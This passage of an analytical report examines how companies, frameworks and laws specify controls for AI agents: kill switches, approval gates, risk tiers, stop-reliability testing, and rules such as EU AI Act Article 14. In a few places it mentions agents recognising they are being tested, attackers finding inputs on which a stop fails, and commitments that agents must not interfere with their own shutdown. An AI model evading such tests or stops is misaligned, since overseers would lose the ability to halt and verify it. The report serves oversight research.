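| Engineering work and upkeep | 22 |
| A less capable or less useful agent | 12 |
| Delay to other business priorities | 10 |
| Time that the schedule didn't allow | 9 |
| Extra computing time and money | 6 |

One developer, discussing limits on an agent's tools, said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Lee and colleagues see this as part of a general conflict, in which companies add autonomy to make a product attractive and then remove some of it to reduce the risk. Teams that balance appeal and risk differently will build different controls even when they worry about the same failure.

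Divided responsibility was another obstacle. Fifteen developers said they had limited control over risks in other teams' components, or regarded those risks as someone else's job. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the tool's owners did not make fixing it a priority, so the team had to work around it. If teams within one company have this problem, a company that buys its model, platform and gateway from three suppliers can expect it too.

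The study covers only one company, records what developers said rather than what they built, and recruited people who had already worked on reducing an agent's risks. Less careful teams may give up controls more readily. The three researchers who coded the interviews also worked for IBM at the time, although they developed their categories with colleagues outside the company.

Anthropic takes a more favourable view of commercial pressure. It told NIST that market incentives are "broadly aligned" with better security, because large companies and regulated industries demand guarantees before they trust agents with sensitive work. It cites its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, as an example of careful expansion. Anthropic first released it to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering it to all paying users. The IBM interviews partly support this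 view, since one developer prioritised the risk of personal data leaks because clients kept asking about it.

But customers can press only for what they know about. Enterprise platforms, whose customers should be the most demanding, had the largest share of missing safety information in the index. Those customers may get more information under contract than the public does, but one that has never compared vendors' stop times is unlikely to insist on a faster stop.

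The evidence that companies use incompatible controls to keep customers is weaker. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors often promote their own connectors to outside tools over open ones, and that 23 of the 30 agents were fully closed-source. These findings are consistent with companies wanting to tie customers to a platform, but they don't show that any company made its stop or approval system incompatible for that purpose.

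### No common yardstick

Developers who can't measure how well a control works have little reason to settle on the same one. Ten of the 35 IBM developers had trouble assessing their agent's risks. One, who worked on a legal agent, said there was almost no way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they relied on another language model.

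The responses to NIST describe the same problem across the industry. Anthropic says that agent security is improving but that there is no agreed way to measure the improvement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the field as new and agents as still hard to evaluate. Khan and colleagues add that monitoring and audit tools don't work together, so their results are hard to combine.

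Several respondents want NIST to help fill the gap. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) compares their proposals. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, Lockheed Martin for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, and Princeton researchers for standard ways to evaluate reliability. The Princeton response argues that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. At the refund shop's 600 refunds a day, the lower figure would mean about four failures a week and the higher one about two a year.

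The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) asks NIST for a similar level of detail on human oversight, turning "human-in-the-loop" into "specific, testable practices" for coding agents, with named roles, approval gates, required documentation and criteria for when oversight is adequate.

The lack of measures probably allows differences to persist more than it creates them. If buyers can't compare stopping times, a vendor whose agent takes a minute to stop loses no sales to one whose agent takes a second. But a published standard doesn't guarantee that companies will adopt it. Any agent could sign its web requests using HTTP Message Signatures, but ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that did. Six others presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. A company whose agent does better when websites can't recognise it has a reason not to adopt the standard.

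### Agreement on principles, less on interfaces

Companies look much more alike in their general aims. The Singapore Consensus companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. An agent should have only the access its task needs (least privilege), a traceable identity, and an auditable record of its actions. Developers should test it before release, harden it against attack, and keep it stable when many agents interact. Once it is running, people should be able to monitor it, interrupt it, understand its decisions and oversee the important ones. According to the report, different jurisdictions have arrived at similar principles, and leading AI companies and platforms have independently built similar controls.

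OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain each built in a pause before certain actions so that a person can decide whether the agent goes ahead. Huawei and OpenAI both say that an agent must not interfere with its own shutdown. No binding standard required any of this, which suggests that the practical problems of running agents push designers in similar directions.

Some of the agreement may simply arise because staff from many of the leading companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus and security engineers learn much the same principles. The companion report also looked for cases in which several sources had reached the same answer, so it was more likely to find agreement than conflict. It describes its findings as exploratory and acknowledges that there is less convergence on agents than in more established areas of AI risk.

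Companies can all follow the principle of least privilege with controls that don't work together. AWS limits an agent through permissions in a cloud account, Anthropic confines Claude Code to certain files and network connections, and Consensys lets a wallet's owner grant and revoke authority. But the shop couldn't load its AWS permissions into a wallet, or use either to control which files Claude Code may edit. An assessor who checked only for least privilege would pass all three products without learning whether one set of rules could govern them.

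Shared tools are more common for principles from established security engineering, while the companion report finds large gaps in the control of many agents working together and of the tools they obtain from others. The index shows how far three shared interfaces had spread by the end of 2025:

| What the interface carries | Shared interface | Agents that used or supported it, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
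| Calls to tools | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | 20 |
| Messages between agents | Agent-to-Agent protocol | 6, all enterprise platforms |
| Proof of an agent's identity | HTTP Message Signatures | 1 |

Logging is also moving towards common standards. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, is developing a vendor-neutral way to describe agents' actions. The shop could then search the logs of two companies' agents for refunds without converting one log to the other's format.

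MCP is the clearest success. Anthropic developed it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects. The protocol gives different vendors' agents a common path where the shop can place one policy engine, though it isn't itself a control. Calls that go through a vendor's own connector may bypass that engine, so the preference for proprietary connectors weakens this control as well.

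Staufer and colleagues name no comparable protocol for approvals or emergency stops, and the companion report mainly describes each company's own design for them. Companies may have had more to gain from sharing a way to connect tools than from sharing these controls. Each new tool makes an agent more useful to its buyer, whereas a common stop command mainly helps customers who run agents from several vendors. A shop with agents from three vendors could connect them all to its payment service through MCP and still need three different procedures to stop them.

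## From risk levels to requirements: how the mapping works and where it fails

A shop that uses agents from three vendors may need a different procedure to stop each one, but it can still hold all three to the same requirement if they belong to the same risk tier. In a tiering scheme, someone scores an agent on a list of risk factors, a rule turns the scores into a tier, and a list attaches controls to that tier. Each step can fail on its own. Two people may score the same agent differently, the rule may assign the wrong tier, or a control may be too vague to check.

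*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes all three steps in enough detail to work through them by hand. The framework is for risk officers, developers and regulators.

### One agent, two scores

The framework scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. The third column below applies the rubric to the refund agent, assuming it settles tickets by itself while an operator watches. The last column is the profile Liu and colleagues publish for a typical "transaction/commerce" agent.

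| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Refund agent | Published profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 | 1 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 | 1 |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing harm | 3 | 1 |
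| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 2 | 1 |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Draws inferences or combines data across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes | 2 | 1 |
| Total (average) | | 24 (2.00) | 15 (1.25) |
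| Tier | | 3 (high) | 2 (medium) |

The two columns would lead to different tiers even if they differed only on action authority. The refund agent pays out money, so it scores 3, and a single 3 puts an agent in Tier 3. In the published profile, action authority scores 1, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise, even though Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases, payments and claims. The profile also treats their actions as fully reversible and confined to one internal system, but a refund sent through an outside payment service is neither.

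The profiles are illustrations, and Liu and colleagues tell users to score their own systems. An organisation that does this carefully would reach Tier 3, but one in a hurry could look up "transaction agent", copy the scores and stop at Tier 2. It could also look under "autonomous agents", where the examples include customer service agents that independently resolve tickets. That profile averages 2.33 and falls in Tier 3, although its score for action authority is only 2.

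Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of the framework. *Agentic Accountability*, by the independent researcher Bahidika (2026), gives some idea of how far people disagree. It sorts individual actions into four tiers according to what is at stake and how easily someone can undo them. Bahidika applied the tiers to 177 cases in the AI Incident Database, which three annotators had classified independently. Their agreement on the tier ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa,

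κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two people agree and *pₑ* the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone produced 40% agreement (an invented figure), the annotators would have agreed on about 75% to 86% of cases. Up to a quarter of the incidents would then have ended up in different tiers. The annotators also knew what had gone wrong in each case, whereas a company scores its agent before anything has happened.

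Refunds show how easily such disagreements arise. Bahidika lists "issue refund" among the actions that need a person's approval by default, but also describes an agent that may issue small refunds by itself, and calls a mistaken refund by that agent reversible. A shop could therefore cite the same framework either to require a manager's approval for a €5 refund or to skip it.

### An average that never matters

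The second step turns twelve scores into a tier. If *M* is the highest score and *A* the average, Liu and colleagues' rules are:

- Tier 3 if *M* = 3
- Tier 2 if *M* = 2 or *A* ≥ 1.5
- Tier 1 if *M* = 1 and *A* < 1.5

An agent also goes into Tier 3 if it reaches the top of a separate five-level autonomy scale, where the user can only monitor it.

Liu and colleagues include the average to separate low from medium risk, but it can't do this. If the highest score is 1, all twelve scores are 1 and the average is exactly 1. If any score is 2, the agent is in Tier 2, even when the other eleven are 1 and the average is only about 1.08. Apart from the autonomy scale, the tier equals the highest score.

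An autonomy level of 3 or 4 raises an agent to Tier 2 if its scores are "borderline" between low and medium, but the paper doesn't define "borderline". Two assessors could therefore put an agent with twelve scores of 1 and an autonomy level of 3 in different tiers.

Liu and colleagues use the highest score deliberately. They argue, with good reason, that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. If an agent can send €6,000 to the wrong person, its lack of long-term memory does not make that less dangerous. An average would hide the danger, as it nearly does in their profile of a decision-support agent, which averages only 1.42 even though the agent may handle regulated data.

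The rule that best protects against a hidden danger is also the most sensitive to disagreement between assessors, because one misjudged score can decide the tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and an assessor has a 3% chance of wrongly giving one on each of the 12 dimensions. If these mistakes are independent, the agent has a 31% chance of being placed in Tier 3 (1 − 0.97¹²). If the tier depended on the average score instead, changing one score from 1 to 3 would raise that average by only 0.17.

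It also tends to put agents in the upper tiers. Of the seven published profiles, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2, because it keeps some memory and may read confidential code. Elsewhere in the same paper, Liu and colleagues expect such a tool to be in Tier 1.

### What Tier 2 asks for

Liu and colleagues give examples of the controls for each tier:

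| Tier | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| 1, standard | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, enhanced | Limits on model behaviour, "kill switch implementation", enhanced monitoring |
| 3, rigorous | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting, possibly approval by the board |

The controls come from a separate catalogue, and the paper doesn't define "kill switch implementation". A shop in Tier 2 could therefore use Microsoft's, MuleSoft's or Okta's switch, although each stops something different. The code-suggestion tool also needs a kill switch, even though it takes no actions to stop.

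A shop that scores its refund agent correctly still has this problem. The examples for Tier 3 don't include a stop, and the paper doesn't state whether a higher tier inherits the controls of the one below. The sensible reading is that it does, but Tier 3 would then include the same undefined switch. None of the controls added at Tier 3 would by itself block a €6,000 refund, because an outside validator or a regulator would normally see the refund only after it was made.

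Users can also tick additional risk factors, such as processing financial transactions, which influence the controls the framework recommends without changing the tier. The shop might get better advice this way, but a regulator who knew only that the agent was in Tier 2 wouldn't know which extra controls applied.

### Controls tied to capabilities

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a framework, also abbreviated to ARC, that is separate from the country's Model AI Governance Framework. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) starts with what an agent can do, such as execute business transactions or publish official communications. Its draft register links these capabilities, and the agent's components and design, to 46 risks and 88 controls. A company using the framework rates each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for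 likelihood, then deals with those that reach the company's thresholds for both.

In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the internet starts with 38 applicable risks. The company sets thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls to adopt or adapt. In a second example, an agent writes and deploys web apps, and the company sets both thresholds at 3, which leaves 25 of 48 risks.

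Khoo and colleagues intend companies to differ in their appetite for risk, but this means the same agent with the same scores can need a control in one company and not in another. Suppose two shops run identical refund agents and both rate "unauthorised execution of business transactions" at 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood. A shop with the first set of thresholds can drop the risk from its list, while a shop with the second must deal with it.

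The controls are much more specific than "kill switch implementation". For business transactions, one control lets the agent propose a payment but leaves a separate controller to execute it. An assessor could verify this by checking whether the agent holds the payment credential. Another calls for confirmation through a separate channel when a transaction looks risky. For agents that write code, the register requires an isolated environment with network access blocked by default, which an assessor could test quickly.

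Each control also has a level. Companies must adopt Level 0 controls as written, may adapt Level 1 controls "meaningfully", and should consider Level 2 controls for high-risk systems. None of the four controls written for business transactions is at Level 0. One Level 1 control requires explicit user confirmation before any transaction. The shop handles 600 refunds a day, so it would probably adapt this control by asking the manager to confirm only refunds above €100. Another shop might set the threshold at €1,000.

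Some wording remains loose even at Level 0. Agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse must allow "immediate interruptability", but no time limit defines "immediate". The register also lists human approval for high-impact actions twice, at Level 0 for actions taken with tools and at Level 1 for actions in general, so the shop can't easily tell whether it may adapt the rule. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

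### Evidence for each tier

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), which covers code that agents write for banks and other regulated companies, attaches both controls and evidence to each tier. Tier 1 is the strictest.

| Tier | What a person does | Evidence of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves the plan before the agent writes code, then approves deployment | Reviewer's identity, times, decision and reasons, signed authorisation |
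| 2 | Approves deployment | Reviewer's identity and signed authorisation |
| 3 | Steps in only if monitoring finds a problem | None, as deployment is automatic |

Every tier also requires test results, security scans and monitoring records, so an auditor can ask for a particular file instead of accepting a statement that people oversee the agent. The signature shows that a named person approved the code, though that person may not have read it.

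Kang assigns the tier with an algorithm, so two assessors who enter the same facts must get the same answer. Code for functions that a regulator considers strategic, such as credit approval, goes into Tier 1, and code that directly affects customers goes into Tier 2. As a safeguard, a task should also go into Tier 1 if the system isn't confident of its classification or if the code is one step away from a strategic function.

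As printed, however, the algorithm applies the Tier 2 rules before these safeguards. If the system is unsure about a change to internal code, the confidence check assigns the change to Tier 1. But if the same uncertain change affected customers directly, the algorithm would return Tier 2 before checking confidence. The riskier change would then get lighter oversight, which contradicts Kang's theorem that raising any risk factor never reduces oversight. Running all the rules and keeping the strictest result would fix this. The mistake is easy to find because Kang published the rules in full, an advantage over schemes that leave the tier to judgement.

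A task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance team. But a low rejection rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped reading the code. Kang recognises reviewer fatigue as a threat and proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change the code, but doesn't include these measures in the conditions for moving to a lighter tier.

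Kang estimates that the scheme preserves 84% to 97% of the speed of ungoverned coding agents. Kang calculated this range from assumed speeds and assumed shares of work in each tier, because no company has yet supplied deployment data.

### A tier that depends on the logs

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, interpret a low rejection rate in nearly the opposite way. Their working draft comes from a group around MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and its first author formerly headed a US banking regulator. The draft proposes five autonomy tiers, T0 to T4, adapted from the levels of driving automation. In T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

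For a bank's agent to qualify as T2, the approval log must show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers consistently accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, even if approval prompts are switched on. They also suggest planting harmless but incorrect proposals, counting how many the reviewers catch, and blocking the rest before they take effect. This would measure how often reviewers catch errors, which Anthropic's approval rates don't.

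At the refund shop, a manager who approves 200 refunds in ten minutes spends three seconds on each. The shop could still claim the lowest autonomy score under Liu and colleagues' rubric because a person approves every action, but the log would count against the shop under Hsu and colleagues' scheme. Hsu and colleagues haven't yet decided what approval speed is too fast, and they list consistent classification by different reviewers as an open research question.

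The tier is one of four parts of a "Profile", which also records where the agent works, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. A bank can support each part with its own documents (Level 1), its own tests (Level 2) or tests by an independent assessor (Level 3). The overall level is the lowest of the four:

*L* = min(*L*ₜ, *L*ₒ, *L*ₐ, *L*ᴄ).

If an independent assessor has tested everything except the controls, for which the bank supplies only documents, the overall level is 1, because a strong result elsewhere can't make up for an untested stop mechanism. Certain changes, such as adding a higher-consequence action or removing a critical control, ordinarily void the Profile. In the draft's examples, the Profile also expires after a month.

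The scheme doesn't complete the third step, however. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators, and the Profile records whether the chosen controls work. Their catalogue of 55 controls includes "a tested kill switch". The word "tested" is an improvement, but the catalogue doesn't set a time limit or define a successful stop. A reader of two Profiles could see how each bank had tested its switch, but the tests might differ.

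The numbering adds a smaller obstacle for anyone who works with several of these schemes:

| Scheme | What it grades | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The whole agent | Tier 1: standard controls | Tier 3: rigorous controls |
| Khoo and colleagues | Each control | Level 0: adopt as written | Level 2: recommended for high-risk systems |
| Kang | A coding task | Tier 1: strictest oversight | Tier 3: automated, with monitoring |
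| Hsu and colleagues | A deployed agent's autonomy | T0: no power to act | T4: acts without approval at the time |
| Bahidika | A single action | T1: automatic, with logging | T4: forbidden, or several people must authorise it |

A supplier who promises "Tier 1 oversight" could mean the strictest level or the lightest. The unit being graded also matters. Grading each action separately lets the refund agent look up orders freely while a person approves payments, but it can miss five refunds of €180 that are acceptable individually but not together. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and proposes checking combinations of actions as well.

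### A mapping that ends in a number

Industrial safety engineers have a more mature method for turning risks into requirements, set out in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down equipment in a chemical plant. Engineers start with a hazard and specify a safety function to counter it, for example closing a valve within two seconds when the pressure exceeds a limit. They then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), based on how reliable it has to be.

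For functions that have to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of average probabilities that the function fails dangerously when needed. The last column shows how many tests without a failure would demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that the probability is no higher than the top of each range.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Failure-free trials needed |
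|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

The shop could apply the same reasoning to its stop mechanism. Suppose the refund agent has one runaway fault a year, and the shop will accept a fault that the stop fails to halt once in 50 years. The highest acceptable probability of failure is

*p* = tolerable frequency / frequency of demands = (1/50) / 1 = 2%,

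which falls within SIL 1. The shop would still have to define a successful stop, for instance with the earlier two-second limit on new refunds.

The agent schemes usually grade an agent, a task or an action and then name a device, whereas IEC 61508 grades the function that provides the protection. A plant can have one function at SIL 1 and another at SIL 3, just as the shop might need a more reliable spending breaker than email filter. The standard has a separate scale, in dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act frequently. A policy engine that checks 600 refunds a day would belong on that scale.

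A vendor can't earn a SIL from test results alone, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for the hardware's design and how engineers develop the software. Unlike a worn-out part, which fails at random, a design error causes the same failure whenever certain conditions arise, and tests may never create those conditions.

### Why 299 trials, and why they may not be enough

If a stop fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, the assessor needs enough trials that a stop with a 1% failure rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

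0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

An assessor therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, they would take about 25 hours, which is feasible with a dummy payment service. Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials to 473. By the same arithmetic, Kang's 20 clean deployments show only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

A vendor can also fail the test with a product that meets the requirement. A stop that fails once in 200 attempts meets the 1% requirement, but has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials in a row. To be fairly sure of passing, a vendor needs a product that fails far less often than the requirement allows.

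The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the trials resemble real use. All three assumptions are harder to justify for agents.

Suppose the assessor reaches 299 by running 23 test tickets 13 times each. If the result depends only on the ticket, the assessor has just 23 independent trials, which can't rule out a failure rate of 12%. Agents can also share faults. Hsu and colleagues warn that agents built on one platform may all inherit a compromised tool or a credential with too much access. Testing 299 copies of the refund agent would then test the same fault 299 times.

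The failure rate can change whenever the shop updates its model, harness or tools. Engineers can estimate how quickly a valve will wear out and schedule inspections, but a new version of a model may suddenly behave differently, and the results of earlier trials then no longer apply.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that tests resemble real use. Hsu and colleagues note that test environments omit much of the complexity of production. They also ask how benchmarks can stay trustworthy when agents recognise that they are being tested. An attacker makes the assumption even harder to satisfy by looking for the one kind of ticket on which the stop fails. A 1% failure rate across ordinary tickets then gives little reassurance, since the attacker can send the kind that fails every time.

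These problems are much smaller for a control that doesn't depend on the model. If the tool gateway rejects every call after a stop command, it doesn't matter whether the model has recognised the test or read a persuasive ticket. The gateway is ordinary software that an assessor can test under heavy load, with a full queue and during a payment. The failure rate of an instruction such as "no more refunds" changes with the model. The 299 trials are therefore more informative about stops outside the model than about whether the agent obeys instructions.

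### What undefined controls do to a tier

The first consequence is that agents in the same tier can have very different protection. Vendors' manuals document the differences between their kill switches. Suppose two shops with Tier 2 agents have the fault described earlier, and each agent wrongly refunds €50 every second. One shop's kill switch takes effect after two seconds, so the shop loses €100 after pressing it. The other shop's kill switch disables the agent's account but leaves a token that works for another hour, so that shop loses €180,000. These losses are inferred from how the products work, because no study has compared actual losses among agents in the same tier.

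Audits may also check that a control is present without checking that it works. According to Hsu and colleagues, the control catalogues that banks use assess whether controls exist, without observing how running systems are configured. Microsoft's self-assessment of its toolkit has the same limit. An auditor who checked only for presence would pass a policy engine in log-only mode, which blocks nothing. How often this happens is unknown. Hsu and colleagues expect tests at banks to uncover controls that appear in documents but not in the running system, but those tests are still a proposal.

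Undefined controls could also prevent companies from learning from each other's incidents. This is an inference, supported only indirectly by Khan and colleagues' complaint that monitoring and audit tools don't work together. Analysts can pool incidents by any feature that a database records consistently. Bahidika, for example, found that 26 of 41 incidents with tangible harm involved medium or high autonomy. Even so, this doesn't show that autonomy raises the risk, because nobody knows what share of all systems in use has medium or high autonomy.

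For stops, the basic record would be the number of attempts and failures. Suppose three shops each report 100 stops without a failure. If all three mean that no refund went out more than two seconds after the stop, and the stops are similar enough to combine, the 300 results support a failure rate below 1%, while each shop's own 100 support only a rate below 3%. But if one shop counts ended processes, another counts blocked models and the third counts revoked tokens, the results can't be combined. Each shop would then need about 200 more trials to support a rate below 1%.

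## What laws and standards bodies require so far

Three shops can combine their results only if someone gives them the same definition of a stop. A law or standard can specify a control at four levels of detail. It can name the control ("a kill switch"), describe its function (the agent sends no more refunds), set a performance level (within two seconds), or give a test method. The main documents published by December 2026 rarely go beyond describing the function. They contain few numbers, most of which are not about stopping an agent.

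### Seven binding instruments out of forty

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examines forty laws, standards, international declarations and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. The requirements in the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on AI apply to a running system. Those in the other four (two Chinese measures, a second Korean act and a Californian law) apply to a service or the right to use it.

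The fraction depends partly on how one counts. Perez counts thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots separately, although they deal with the same problem and none requires a stop. Counting them as one would change the fraction from seven in forty to seven in 28. Some of the forty, such as company policies, could never be legally binding. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it may miss binding stop rules for self-driving cars.

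The table sorts the main instruments by how much they specify about stopping:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it specifies about stopping | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A "stop" button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | Function |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Anyone a government agency asks to activate a shutdown | "Emergency shutdown" | Name |
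| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers | Fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident | Name |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services | Providers | Limit functions or stop the service if there is a major security threat, and keep records | Function |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Companies that license out generative AI | Revoke a licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled labelling | Performance level, for the licence only |
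| *Key Practices* of three US agencies | Nobody | Shut down affected runs automatically, and check the shutdown mechanism before restarting | Function, plus a check with no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | A rollback plan and support for turning features off | Name |
| China's TC260-005 guidelines | Nobody | "Emergency intervention mechanisms" | Name |

The Californian deadline is exact and applies when a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The deadline has little to do with runaway agents, and the system keeps running for every other customer.

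### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to "a halt in a safe state". The deployer assigns those people.

The refund agent is probably exempt from the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Issuing refunds isn't among them, even though a faulty refund agent can lose €180,000 in an hour. Stand-alone systems are classified by their intended purpose, which is a poor guide to how much an agent can do by itself.

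Suppose the shop has a second agent that screens job applicants and emails the rejections. Employment is on the list, so this agent is likely to be high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, having a manager review the agent's decisions wouldn't change that. Splitting the work among three agents wouldn't either, because the draft treats linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

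The Act doesn't define a safe state, so vendors could design the stop function differently and all claim to comply. Suppose a manager presses stop when an agent has rejected 40 applicants and ten more rejection emails are waiting to go out. One vendor might consider the system safe once the agent's process has ended, even though the ten emails still go out. Another might hold the emails, and a third might also return the 40 applicants to the pool.

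Where the stop takes effect also matters. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. None of the forty instruments provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

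The Act also leaves the decision to stop largely to companies. A deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may still create a risk, but the provider writes those instructions. No public authority can shut a system down itself, but national authorities can restrict or recall one, and the Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were designed for products on a market and are too slow for an agent that acts every second. Providers may have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if somebody has died.

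The duty can also fall on a company that can't fulfil it. If the shop sells the screening agent under its own name, the shop becomes the provider and must give its customers the stop button, even though the original vendor may still run the model. The vendor must give the shop reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that the Act ties this help to showing that the product conforms, with no mention of stopping it.

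### How a harmonised standard would fill the gap

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Committees at the European standards organisations draft these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a published standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets the law's requirements.

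A standard for Article 14 could therefore define "a halt in a safe state" in terms an assessor can check. For the screening agent, it might require that no rejection email leaves the mail server more than two seconds after the stop command, and that the stop function passes 299 trials in a row.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026. A quality management system consists of a company's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It could oblige the vendor to record how it tests the stop button, but following the standard creates no presumption that the button works.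 Because EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard under the Act, none covered Article 14 when it appeared.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has also asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November). Choosing a stop time for a standard means deciding how much harm is acceptable. A company that sells slow stop controls has an interest in a generous limit, so outsiders have good reason to want to know who proposed it.

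A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Mondaq puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. The screening agent's vendor therefore has no duty under Article 14 to supply a stop button until December 2027. Perez's count of seven includes the Act because the count covers enacted laws that aren't yet fully in force.

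The delay could help if standards are ready before the duties take effect. Otherwise, vendors will have to interpret "safe state" for themselves, and a regulator or court may be the first to give an authoritative definition, after something has gone wrong.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's law comes closest to giving the government a stop button. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, according to Perez, so a company could lawfully lack the function it is asked to activate.

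Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, doesn't close this gap. The minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after finding a violation. The act also funds research into how the older law's emergency shutdown might work, which suggests that lawmakers regard the technical question as open.

Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Perez thinks it assigns the duty to stop a system more completely than any other national instrument he examined. But the law doesn't specify what "suspended" means for an agent with requests still in progress.

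China's binding rules mainly control content and services. The 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service in serious cases. The 2026 rules on human-like AI services also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service. The provider must then store the records, which few other instruments require. A refund agent with no human-like persona would probably fall outside the 2026 rules.

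TC260, the standards committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, has also written more specific documents. The authorities use its 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements* (TC260-003) to assess generative AI services when they register. The document requires providers to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. This rule resembles a circuit breaker but acts on the user, and the document does not require providers to be able to halt a model.

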